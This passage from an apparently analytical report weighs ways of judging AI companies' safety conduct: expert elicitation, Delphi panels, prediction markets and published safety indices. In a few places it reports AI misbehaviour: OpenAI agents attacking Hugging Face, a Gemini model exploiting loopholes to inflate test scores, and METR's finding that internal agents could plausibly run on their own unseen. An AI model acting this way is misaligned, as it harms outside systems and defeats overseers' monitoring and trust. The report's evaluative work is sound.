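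Critics also doubt that a short test can tell good experts from lucky ones. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that ten test questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The paper also cites several tests in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. To test whether luck explained the differences between experts, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel. If it did, the shuffled panels should look like the real ones, but the real experts differed from one another far more. Some experts therefore do seem to be better than others, but ten questions may still be too few to identify them.

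Calleo also points out that test questions are often related. If they all concern the same year, one unusual event can make a good expert wrong on many of them at once. In his simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. He estimates that the 18 to 21 test questions in three real studies held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If Dora's and Erik's 20 questions are worth only 12 independent ones, Erik's calibration score rises from 0.006 to about 0.06, which is above the cut-off. Dora's weight then falls from about 70 times his to about eight times.

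Nobody seems to have written such a test for AI company staff, but an internal auditor or an embedded evaluator could do so from company records. The questions might include:

- How many days passed between the final safety report on a given model and its release?
- What percentage of the tests that the company's published framework required had staff finished by launch day?
- How many hours did the security team take, on average, to close a critical alert last quarter?

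The questions would have to cover several models, quarters and teams, so that they don't all depend on one launch.

Even a good test might not predict how accurately someone answers questions about risky conduct. An employee has no reason to lie about how long the security team takes to close alerts, so she could earn a high weight on such questions and then use it to protect her manager when asked about a skipped safety test. The method also requires the researcher to link each person's test answers to her later answers, which makes anonymity harder to protect and rules out the garbled surveys described earlier.

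Weights may be most useful when some respondents are very unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) compared plain averaging with Cooke's weights, using language models as the experts. Plain averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but it did badly when unreliable models were included, and Cooke's weights then helped. An open survey of AI workers is more likely to include unreliable respondents than a panel of six senior safety engineers, because it may attract pranksters and people who have never worked at a leading company.

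### The Delphi method

A board member could also let the five employees learn from one another before she combines their answers. In the Delphi method, people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop junior people from deferring to senior ones.

Letting employees see each other's estimates and comments could help a great deal when they know different things. For example, an employee who said 90% might write that a test stopped after two days, and another might reply that a different team repeated it a week later, which she hadn't known. But she might also lower her estimate just because nobody else's was close to it, and the combined estimate would then leave out what she knew. In a small team, her comment might also reveal who she is.

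Either process brings the answers closer together, so agreement in the last round doesn't show that the group is right. In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early use of the method, in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. Later answers were much closer together, but nobody has been able to check them.

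*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, is the largest recent example about AI. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The experts rated 24 risks, but each rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. Before later rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and read one another's anonymous comments.

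The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments took no further measures. The average was 16.6% for "competitive dynamics", the risk closest to developers' conduct, in which a race between developers or states leads them to release unsafe systems.

These are means, so a few very high answers, like the employee's 90%, can raise them considerably. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were, and explain that the averages summarise the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web summary of the study, is less careful. One of its headings states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", which presents the panel's beliefs as measurements.

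The study also can't show which companies behave well, because it rates risks, not companies. The experts rated developers of general-purpose AI high on "responsibility", but this meant how much developers contribute to a risk and how far they can and should deal with it. Only nine of the experts said they worked at a leading AI company, too few to show whether insiders judge risks differently. A Delphi panel on conduct would need questions with checkable answers and many more insiders.

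### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is similar to Delphi but shorter, and it allows more discussion. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each person first looks into the question and gives a private estimate with reasons. The group then sees all the estimates without names and discusses them with a facilitator, who encourages people to explain their differences and check that they understand the question in the same way. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, which doesn't have to agree with anyone else's, and the facilitator combines these, usually by taking the mean.

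Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018). They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always closer to the true values than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved both. Part of the gain came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which should also help with questions about AI companies, since two employees may mean different things by a "skipped" test. Unlike most coral researchers, though, AI company staff might risk their jobs by disagreeing in front of colleagues, so they would probably need to hold the discussion in writing and under pseudonyms.

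### When only a minority knows

Averaging and voting both fail when most people are wrong for the same reason. In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy propose instead asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, as in the Bayesian truth serum. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

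One example question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than the group predicted.

Skipped safety tests could follow the same pattern. Suppose 100 employees are asked whether their company skipped a test. Thirty know that it did and say yes, while the other 70 assume that it ran the test and say no, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer. The 30 know that most colleagues haven't heard and predict that 25% will say yes, while the 70 predict 5%. The average prediction is 11%, but 30% actually say yes, so yes is the surprisingly popular answer.

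Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on American state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of whether skin lesions were harmless or malignant, and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. In these tests the answers already existed and some people were likely to know them, which is also true of many questions about a company's past conduct. The advantage seems smaller for forecasts. When Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2020) used the rule to predict football games, basketball games and the 2018 American elections, it did only slightly better than other methods, and only among people who had shown expertise.

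The rule can also fail when employees are afraid to answer truthfully. If 20 of the 30 employees who know about the skipped test say no out of fear, and nobody's predictions allow for this, only 10% say yes against a prediction of 11%, so the surprisingly popular answer becomes no. False rumours cause the opposite error. If 30 people wrongly believe that the company skipped a test, and think that few others have heard about it, the figures are the same as if those 30 really knew. An investigator could use the result to decide where to look, but it would be unfair to punish anyone because of it.

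### Prediction markets inside companies

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if a claim proves true. Someone who thinks a claim is 40% likely will buy at 30 cents and sell at 50. If the five employees had equal budgets and each bet to maximise the long-run growth of their money, the price would settle at 38 cents, matching the mean of their estimates. Over many questions, people who bet well would gain money and therefore more influence on the price, so a market is another way of weighting people by their record.

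Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed producer of basic materials in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). At all three firms, the markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the company's own experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower, even though few people traded, the rewards were small and some traders might have had motives other than accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary employees have useful knowledge about their company and that a simple mechanism can collect it.

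The main flaw was optimism at Google, where traders overestimated the chance of outcomes good for the company. In an earlier paper on the same markets, Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that new employees were more optimistic and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. The bias shrank as traders gained experience. If AI company staff have a similar bias, they will underestimate the chance that their employer breaks a commitment. The bias may be especially strong among staff at companies about to go public.

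The three companies' markets covered topics such as sales and product launches, which managers wanted to know about. By contrast, few people would know enough to trade in a market on whether the company will skip a required test, and a manager who saw the price rise could ask who had been buying. The engineer who runs the test could even buy contracts on failure and then make sure that it failed.

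### AI company staff who bet on secrets

Staff at AI companies can make money on public prediction markets by trading on what they know, and the companies have started to punish those who do. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 for using confidential information to trade on such markets. OpenAI didn't name the person or describe the trades.

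Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, records every trade publicly but under pseudonyms. Unusual Whales, a financial analytics firm, found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on events involving OpenAI. In one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. At least some of these traders probably had inside information. But an analyst who searches for well-timed bets will find mostly winners, so the positions can't show how often insiders are right.

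In May, American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with fraud and money laundering. AP's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data* (2026) reports that he allegedly made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on who would appear in Google's list of the most searched people of 2025. He allegedly bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar first, then placed new bets when internal data showed the singer D4vd ahead. The market gave D4vd little chance at the time, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. Spagnuolo asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

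If the allegation is true, one person with access to the data knew far more than the whole market. Google said the tool he used was open to all its employees. But he would have looked up the answer, which takes much less judgement than estimating whether a shortened test is dangerous.

People already bet on what AI companies will do. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* counted more than a dozen Polymarket contracts on Anthropic's planned sale of shares, and as of 28 October people had traded $6 million on its timing alone. A public market on whether an AI company would break its safety commitments might be quite accurate if insiders traded in it, but it would also reward them for leaking secrets and, in some cases, for causing the misconduct. A regulator who wants this information would do better to run a private market with modest prizes or ask staff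 for probabilities.

### Why a hundred colleagues can count as three

Whichever method the board member chooses, asking more employees reliably makes the estimate more accurate only if they make different mistakes. Colleagues may make the same mistakes because they attend the same briefings, hear the same rumours and own the same shares. In Google's internal prediction markets, people who sat within a few feet of one another traded in similar ways.

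Suppose each of n people makes errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Averaging their answers then reduces the error only as much as averaging this number of independent people would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Survey statisticians use the same correction, which comes from Leslie Kish, when they interview several people from one household or village. Calleo applies a closely related correction to test questions.

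| People asked | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of their estimates can't be more accurate than the average of about 3.3 (1/0.3) independent estimates, however many people are asked. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first 20 people. Suppose staff estimate what percentage of required tests their company completed, and each is typically wrong by 20 percentage points. The average of 100 estimates would typically be wrong by two points if the errors were independent, but by about 11 if they had a correlation of 0.3.

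The relevant correlation is between people's errors, not their answers. A hundred engineers who all saw a test stop early will agree because they are right. Researchers need questions with known answers to distinguish this from a shared mistake. Without such results for AI company staff, the correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. It may be too high for a simple fact that each person saw directly, and too low for a belief about managers' intentions that everyone got from the same chat group.

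Shared errors also make extremising dangerous. A researcher who treats 100 colleagues as independent witnesses could turn a mild common suspicion into near-certainty.

Choosing people from different places helps much more than adding people from the same one. Suppose the 100 respondents come from ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups. Each group is then worth about 2.7 independent people, and all ten are worth about 27. Ten teams in one company would be less independent than these groups, since they have the same chief executive and the same share price. Former employees, contractors and embedded evaluators might come closer, particularly if the researcher asks each for a private estimate before they talk to one another.

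## How expert indices grade AI developers

Outside experts see much less than insiders, but they can publish their judgements without risking their jobs. An expert index turns such judgements into a score or grade for each company. The best known for AI is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its July 2026 edition gave none of the nine companies it graded more than a C+. The institute's home page still listed that edition on 2 December, and a search found no later one.

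### From 37 indicators to one grade

The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, produces the index in four steps:

1. Its staff choose the companies and 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets independent experts test a model before release. The indicators fall into six domains.
2. They collect evidence on each indicator from public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey that they e-mail to the companies. For this edition they stopped collecting on 3 June 2026.
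3. Seven outside experts read the evidence. Each of them grades the companies from A+ to F in the domains that match their expertise, using a scale that describes absolute standards.
4. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains.

The reviewers include computer scientists, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and governance specialists, such as Robert Trager of Oxford. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within a domain, which can change the domain's grade a lot. The governance domain, for example, has one indicator for a company's legal structure and three for whistleblowing. Suppose a company deserves an A for its structure and an F on each whistleblowing indicator. A reviewer who weights all four equally would give it a D, but one who gives structure 70% of the weight would give it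 a B-.

Reviewers cannot give one domain more weight than another, because each counts for a sixth of the overall score. The ten indicators on information sharing therefore have as much influence together as the four on governance. One of the ten is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could be very careful about testing and still refuse to sign because it disagrees with the statement.

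The index also measures more than conduct. Four of the nine indicators in the "current harms" domain are benchmarks, which test models. A company could raise its grade there by training a model to refuse more harmful requests, even if its managers kept cutting other tests short. Another indicator covers military use of AI. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about a company's defence contracts and still grade it differently because they disagree about whether such work is wrong.

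### What the letters hide

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The second-to-last column of the table shows the average of the six printed grades on this scale, and the last column shows the institute's published score.

| | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Average of letters | Published score |
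|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 |
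| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Anthropic's six domain grades average 2.55, but its published overall score is 2.66, and every other company's score is also higher than the average of its domain grades. The most likely reason is that the institute averages the exact domain scores and rounds down only when it assigns letters. Anthropic's overall grade is a C+ (2.3), even though 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7). If the domain grades are also rounded down, Anthropic's six letters are consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

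Rounding can reverse the order of two companies. Alibaba Cloud ranks ahead of Z.ai by letter grade, but Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher. Three companies share a C+ for risk assessment, although the institute describes OpenAI as the leader in that area.

Rounding also makes some changes over time look more important than they are. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31, just enough for a C+, while its new score of 2.28 is a C. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed the same. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators and one reviewer, either of which could easily move a score by a few hundredths. The falls at xAI, from 1.17 to 0.65, and at DeepSeek, from 1.02 to 0.47, are harder to explain this way.

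The order of the top four companies doesn't depend much on how the domains are weighted. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. Weights could matter further down, because Z.ai did better than Meta on current harms. Going by the letter grades, Z.ai would overtake Meta if that domain made up about 44% of the total instead of a sixth.

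The published figures also don't show how far the reviewers agreed with each other (inter-rater agreement), and outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A company gets a C if four reviewers all give it a C, but also if two give it an A and two give it an F, and a board member should read those two results very differently. The reviewers' published comments show that they sometimes disagreed. Some found little to evaluate on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that no retaliation had been reported at those companies.

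Such disagreement limits the precision of the scores. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and each typically differs by a full letter from a much larger panel's average. The domain score would typically be off by half a letter, and the overall score by about 0.2 if the errors in the six domains were independent. That is nearly seven times OpenAI's drop of 0.03, and not much less than the gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

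Some errors would affect every company's grade in the same way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades overall, but it would not necessarily have ranked the companies differently, because a reviewer who is equally harsh on everyone lowers all the scores together. The ranking is therefore better evidence about the companies than the fact that none of them got an A.

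### Where insiders' knowledge enters

The reviewers did not interview or survey staff, so they learned what insiders know only through second-hand sources, including leaks to the press. The Future of Life Institute credits investigative journalism with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed.

The index also has an indicator for how companies have treated staff who spoke up. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, although they thought its written whistleblowing policy was reasonable. For OpenAI, they cited the disputed dismissal of its safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, so the grade partly depends on an unresolved allegation.

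The absence of reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, like the number of whistleblowing cases, may reveal little about how these companies treat critics. Reviewers will reward secretive companies if they treat the lack of reports as a good sign, and punish companies where nothing has gone wrong if they treat it as a bad one.

The company survey is the most direct way for insiders' knowledge to reach the graders, and nearly half of its questions are about whistleblowing policies. However, the company answers it, not individual staff, so an engineer who knows her employer's answer is misleading can correct it only by leaking.

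The five companies that completed the survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, are also the five highest-ranked. Companies that behave well may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and one indicator rewards it directly. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall could be due to the missing survey response rather than xAI's conduct.

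Reviewers can miss serious problems, as the events of the summer showed. They thought OpenAI's risk assessment was the broadest of any company's, but about five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers could not have known that the two employees had warned earlier that monitoring during tests was poor. They did notice a related weakness. OpenAI had disclosed that external testing was finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, so nobody outside had assessed the risks of that period. OpenAI still got the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the grade alone did not show this weakness.

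### Scoring written policy against fixed criteria

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing risks from AI, has a much narrower focus. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks that 12 companies had published, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It did not consider anything else the companies had written or done.

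The assessment uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, depending on how fully the document being graded covers it. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The criteria have fixed weights and are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

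The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) contains an earlier set of scores on SaferAI's criteria, which shows how the weights work. One topic was whether a company had set a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. xAI scored 90% for describing its tolerance in words, 75% for putting at least some of it in numbers and 50% for putting it fully in numbers. These three criteria had equal weights, so xAI averaged about 71% on them. Together they made up 80% of the topic. The other 20% was for explaining how the company had chosen its tolerance, on which xAI scored zero. Its topic score was therefore 0.8 × 71%, or 57%. Anthropic scored 7% on the topic and Google DeepMind 3%.

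xAI's written policy was therefore far ahead of its rivals' on this topic. But Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 that same month without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. It then replaced its draft framework with a final version that left out specific capability thresholds. In the later paper, every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance. A score for written policy can quickly reflect a weakened policy because the text changes, but it doesn't measure whether a company keeps its remaining commitments.

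In that paper Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its competitors on each criterion would have scored 54%. Each of these practices is one that at least one company had already committed to, which weakens the excuse that better frameworks are impractical.

Readers can check these scores much more easily than those of the AI Safety Index. Anthropic's four dimension scores are 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which do average 34%. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published the score, their reasoning and any relevant quotations from the company's framework. A company that believes it deserves 50% on a criterion instead of 25% can point to the sentence it thinks the researchers misread.

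Scoring against fixed criteria still takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether a vague paragraph "partially" or "moderately" meets a criterion. One researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This may well have improved the scores, but it doesn't show how often people scoring the documents separately would agree. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose this, and readers can inspect G42's scores for signs of favouritism.

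The method's greatest weakness is that it gives companies credit for having a process, even if the process is bad. A company can earn points for defining a danger threshold that it has set too high for any model to ever reach, or for promising an outside audit and then hiring an auditor who knows too little to find anything.

### Whether the ratings agree

The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman produced a third rating, AI Lab Watch (2025), and last updated it in September 2025. It scores companies in seven weighted categories, from risk assessment (27% of the total) to planning (6%). The next table compares it with SaferAI's paper and two editions of the AI Safety Index, the earlier being the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Only five companies appear in all four columns.

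| | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 27% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 17% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 21% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 5% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 3% | 16% | 0.65 |

Anthropic comes first in every column, but its lead ranges from one percentage point to more than half a grade. The order of the other companies differs between columns. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It is 0.8 between the two ratings of July 2025, and 0.7 between SaferAI's ranking and each of those ratings. With only five companies, though, two random rankings would reach 0.7 about one time in eight.

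Meta is the clearest example of why the ratings differ. SaferAI puts it just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives it less than a quarter of Google DeepMind's score. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's has more phrases that leave the company free to decide later. The two ratings other than SaferAI's also count work such as safety research, which Google DeepMind publishes a lot of. A regulator should use SaferAI's scores to learn what a company has promised, but needs something broader to learn what it has done.

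The ratings also rely on some of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its safety frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research in its existential safety domain. AIWI, the whistleblower charity, helped it analyse whistleblowing policies. If SaferAI had overlooked a paragraph in a company's framework, the institute's reviewers could easily have overlooked it too.

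Indices that measure other things rank companies quite differently. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose about their models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that IBM came top with 95 points out of 100 and xAI shared last place with 14, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but the researchers had changed the criteria, so the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became.

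The AI security company Gray Swan tests how models behave, and how well a developer's models do depends heavily on the test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to get a good score in 62.8% of cases, while the best model, from OpenAI, did so in 0.8%. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text. Neither result shows whether Google handled its own safety tests properly.

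Investors have had the same problem for much longer with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies, and sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to see where the differences came from. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation above 0.9.

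About 56% of the divergence arose because agencies measured the same thing differently, for example by judging labour practices from staff turnover or from the number of lawsuits. Another 38% arose because they covered different topics, and only 6% because they weighted the topics differently. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it higher in the others.

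This study measures how much rating agencies disagree, not how accurate they are. When two agencies give very different scores for the same thing, at least one must be wrong, but the study can't show which. Its findings apply fairly well to AI ratings, because both kinds of rater work mostly from what companies disclose. They suggest that the reviewers' freedom to choose weights may be a smaller problem for the AI Safety Index than differences in how they read the evidence. The rater effect may matter too. Anthropic has the highest letter grade, or ties for it, in all six domains. This may be because it is the most careful company in every domain, or because a good impression in one domain raised its grades in others. The institute could test this by using the reviewers' individual grades to check whether those who graded a company generously in one domain also did so in others.

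### Mistral's objection and the case for outside grading

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges many limits of its method. Companies control most of the evidence, so reviewers often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just says little about them. They can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. The institute can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. It also accepts that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document, and that the reviewers' backgrounds influence their grades.

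Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises its approach of releasing open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and run themselves. It said these customers can build in the safety controls that their own use requires. It added that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral also said the framework isn't suited to the way it develops AI.

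This objection is fair for some of the indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by further training. Preventing this is very hard once customers have the weights. Outsiders can also test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and an index that relies on what companies disclose may give too little credit for that.

However, few of the 37 indicators depend on keeping a model's weights secret. Mistral could publish a whistleblowing policy and could have answered the survey. It could also publish a safety framework, which it committed to do at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 but had not done, according to Stelling and colleagues. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open models, and all three scored slightly higher than Mistral.

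Leaving safety to customers doesn't settle the matter either. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told TechCrunch, as quoted by iAfrica, that people who host an open-weight model themselves want it to be reasonably safe by default. Publishing a model's weights also reveals very little about how the company behaved while making it. Someone who downloads a Mistral model can test it for dangerous abilities but can't find out whether the company tested for them before release, or whether anyone there objected.

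The best argument for outside grading is that much of what an index measures is public. Anyone can check whether a company has a safety framework, or whether the new version drops a pledge that was in the old one. On such questions outside experts may be more reliable than staff, who have equity to protect and may never have read the policy. Grading also creates information. When the institute published its previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) described the survey answers of five companies as important new information for the public. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He has an interest in saying so, but more companies answer the survey now than at the start.

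Outside graders can also be given more access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that used their most capable internal models and unpublished information. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without people knowing. A panel that read only public documents could not have established that. But such assessments take much more work and require the companies' consent, which Mistral and xAI might not give.

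### Expert estimates where somebody measured the conduct

No one has checked the AI Safety Index against an independent measure of what the companies did, such as a random audit of their safety tests. Researchers have made such checks on judgements of corruption, which people also try to hide.

Mireille Razafindrakoto and François Roubaud compared experts with ordinary people in *Are International Databases on Corruption Reliable?* (2010). Tens of thousands of people in the main cities of eight African countries were asked in household surveys whether they had experienced bribery or other petty corruption in the past year. The researchers then asked a few hundred experts, including academics, officials and development workers, to estimate what the households in each country had said. Because the experts were predicting answers to a specific question, their errors could not be explained by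 a different idea of what corruption means.

About 13% of people reported experiencing corruption, but on average the experts put the figure at more than half. The experts' estimates were also of little use for ranking the countries, because the countries where they expected the most corruption were generally not the ones where households reported the most. Some households may have been reluctant to admit paying a bribe, which could explain part of the gap, but three out of four victims would have had to conceal it to explain the whole gap.

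The result is a serious warning for any index that asks experts how common hidden misconduct is. It applies less to the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers receive a file of evidence on each company and grade many things that are visible in public. But when these reviewers infer from a handful of news stories how a company treats its staff, or how careful it is in private, their position is more like that of the experts in Africa. Those experts overestimated misconduct, but reviewers who have to take company reports at face value could just as easily underestimate it.

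The institute could copy this design cheaply. It could ask each reviewer to predict what share of a company's staff would say in an anonymous survey that they had seen a required test skipped, and then compare the predictions with the results. The survey would need the protections against fear and non-response described earlier. Without them, a mismatch would not show whether the reviewers or the survey was wrong.

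Benjamin Olken used a physical measure of corruption in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (2009). He studied several hundred Indonesian villages that had received money to build a road. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used, and a survey established local prices. Olken compared the estimated cost with what village officials said they had spent. About a quarter of the money was missing. He also asked villagers how likely they thought corruption in the project was.

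The villagers were more likely to report corruption where more money was missing, and they could distinguish corruption in the road project from other corruption in the village. But the link between their reports and the missing money was very weak. When the missing amount was 10% higher, a villager was only about 0.8% more likely to report any corruption. Villagers were fairly good at noticing overstated prices, which anyone who buys sand can check, but poor at noticing overstated quantities, because nobody can see how much gravel lies under a finished road. The officials seem to have understood this, because they stole almost entirely by overstating quantities.

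Their beliefs were also biased. People in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption, although less money was missing there. This may be because people who distrust their officials watch them more closely. Similarly, the AI company with the worst reputation could attract the most scrutiny and so have less opportunity to misbehave.

How far this applies to AI companies depends on what they have to hide. The officials were stealing, so they had every reason to choose the method that was hardest to detect. An AI company with weak safety practices may just not have improved them yet, in which case its public documents could be a fair guide to what it does in private. But once customers and regulators pay attention to an index, a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to cut back on safety work that reviewers can't see. It could give testers three days instead of three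 weeks and still publish a report of the usual length, and only the people who ran the test would know.

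## How well employees in other industries have judged their own organisations

AI company staff often see things that the reviewers of an index can't, but nobody has checked how well they interpret what they see. Researchers know more about other industries, which have thousands of companies and long records of fines, lawsuits and injuries. They have compared what employees said in reviews, hotline reports and surveys with what happened later.

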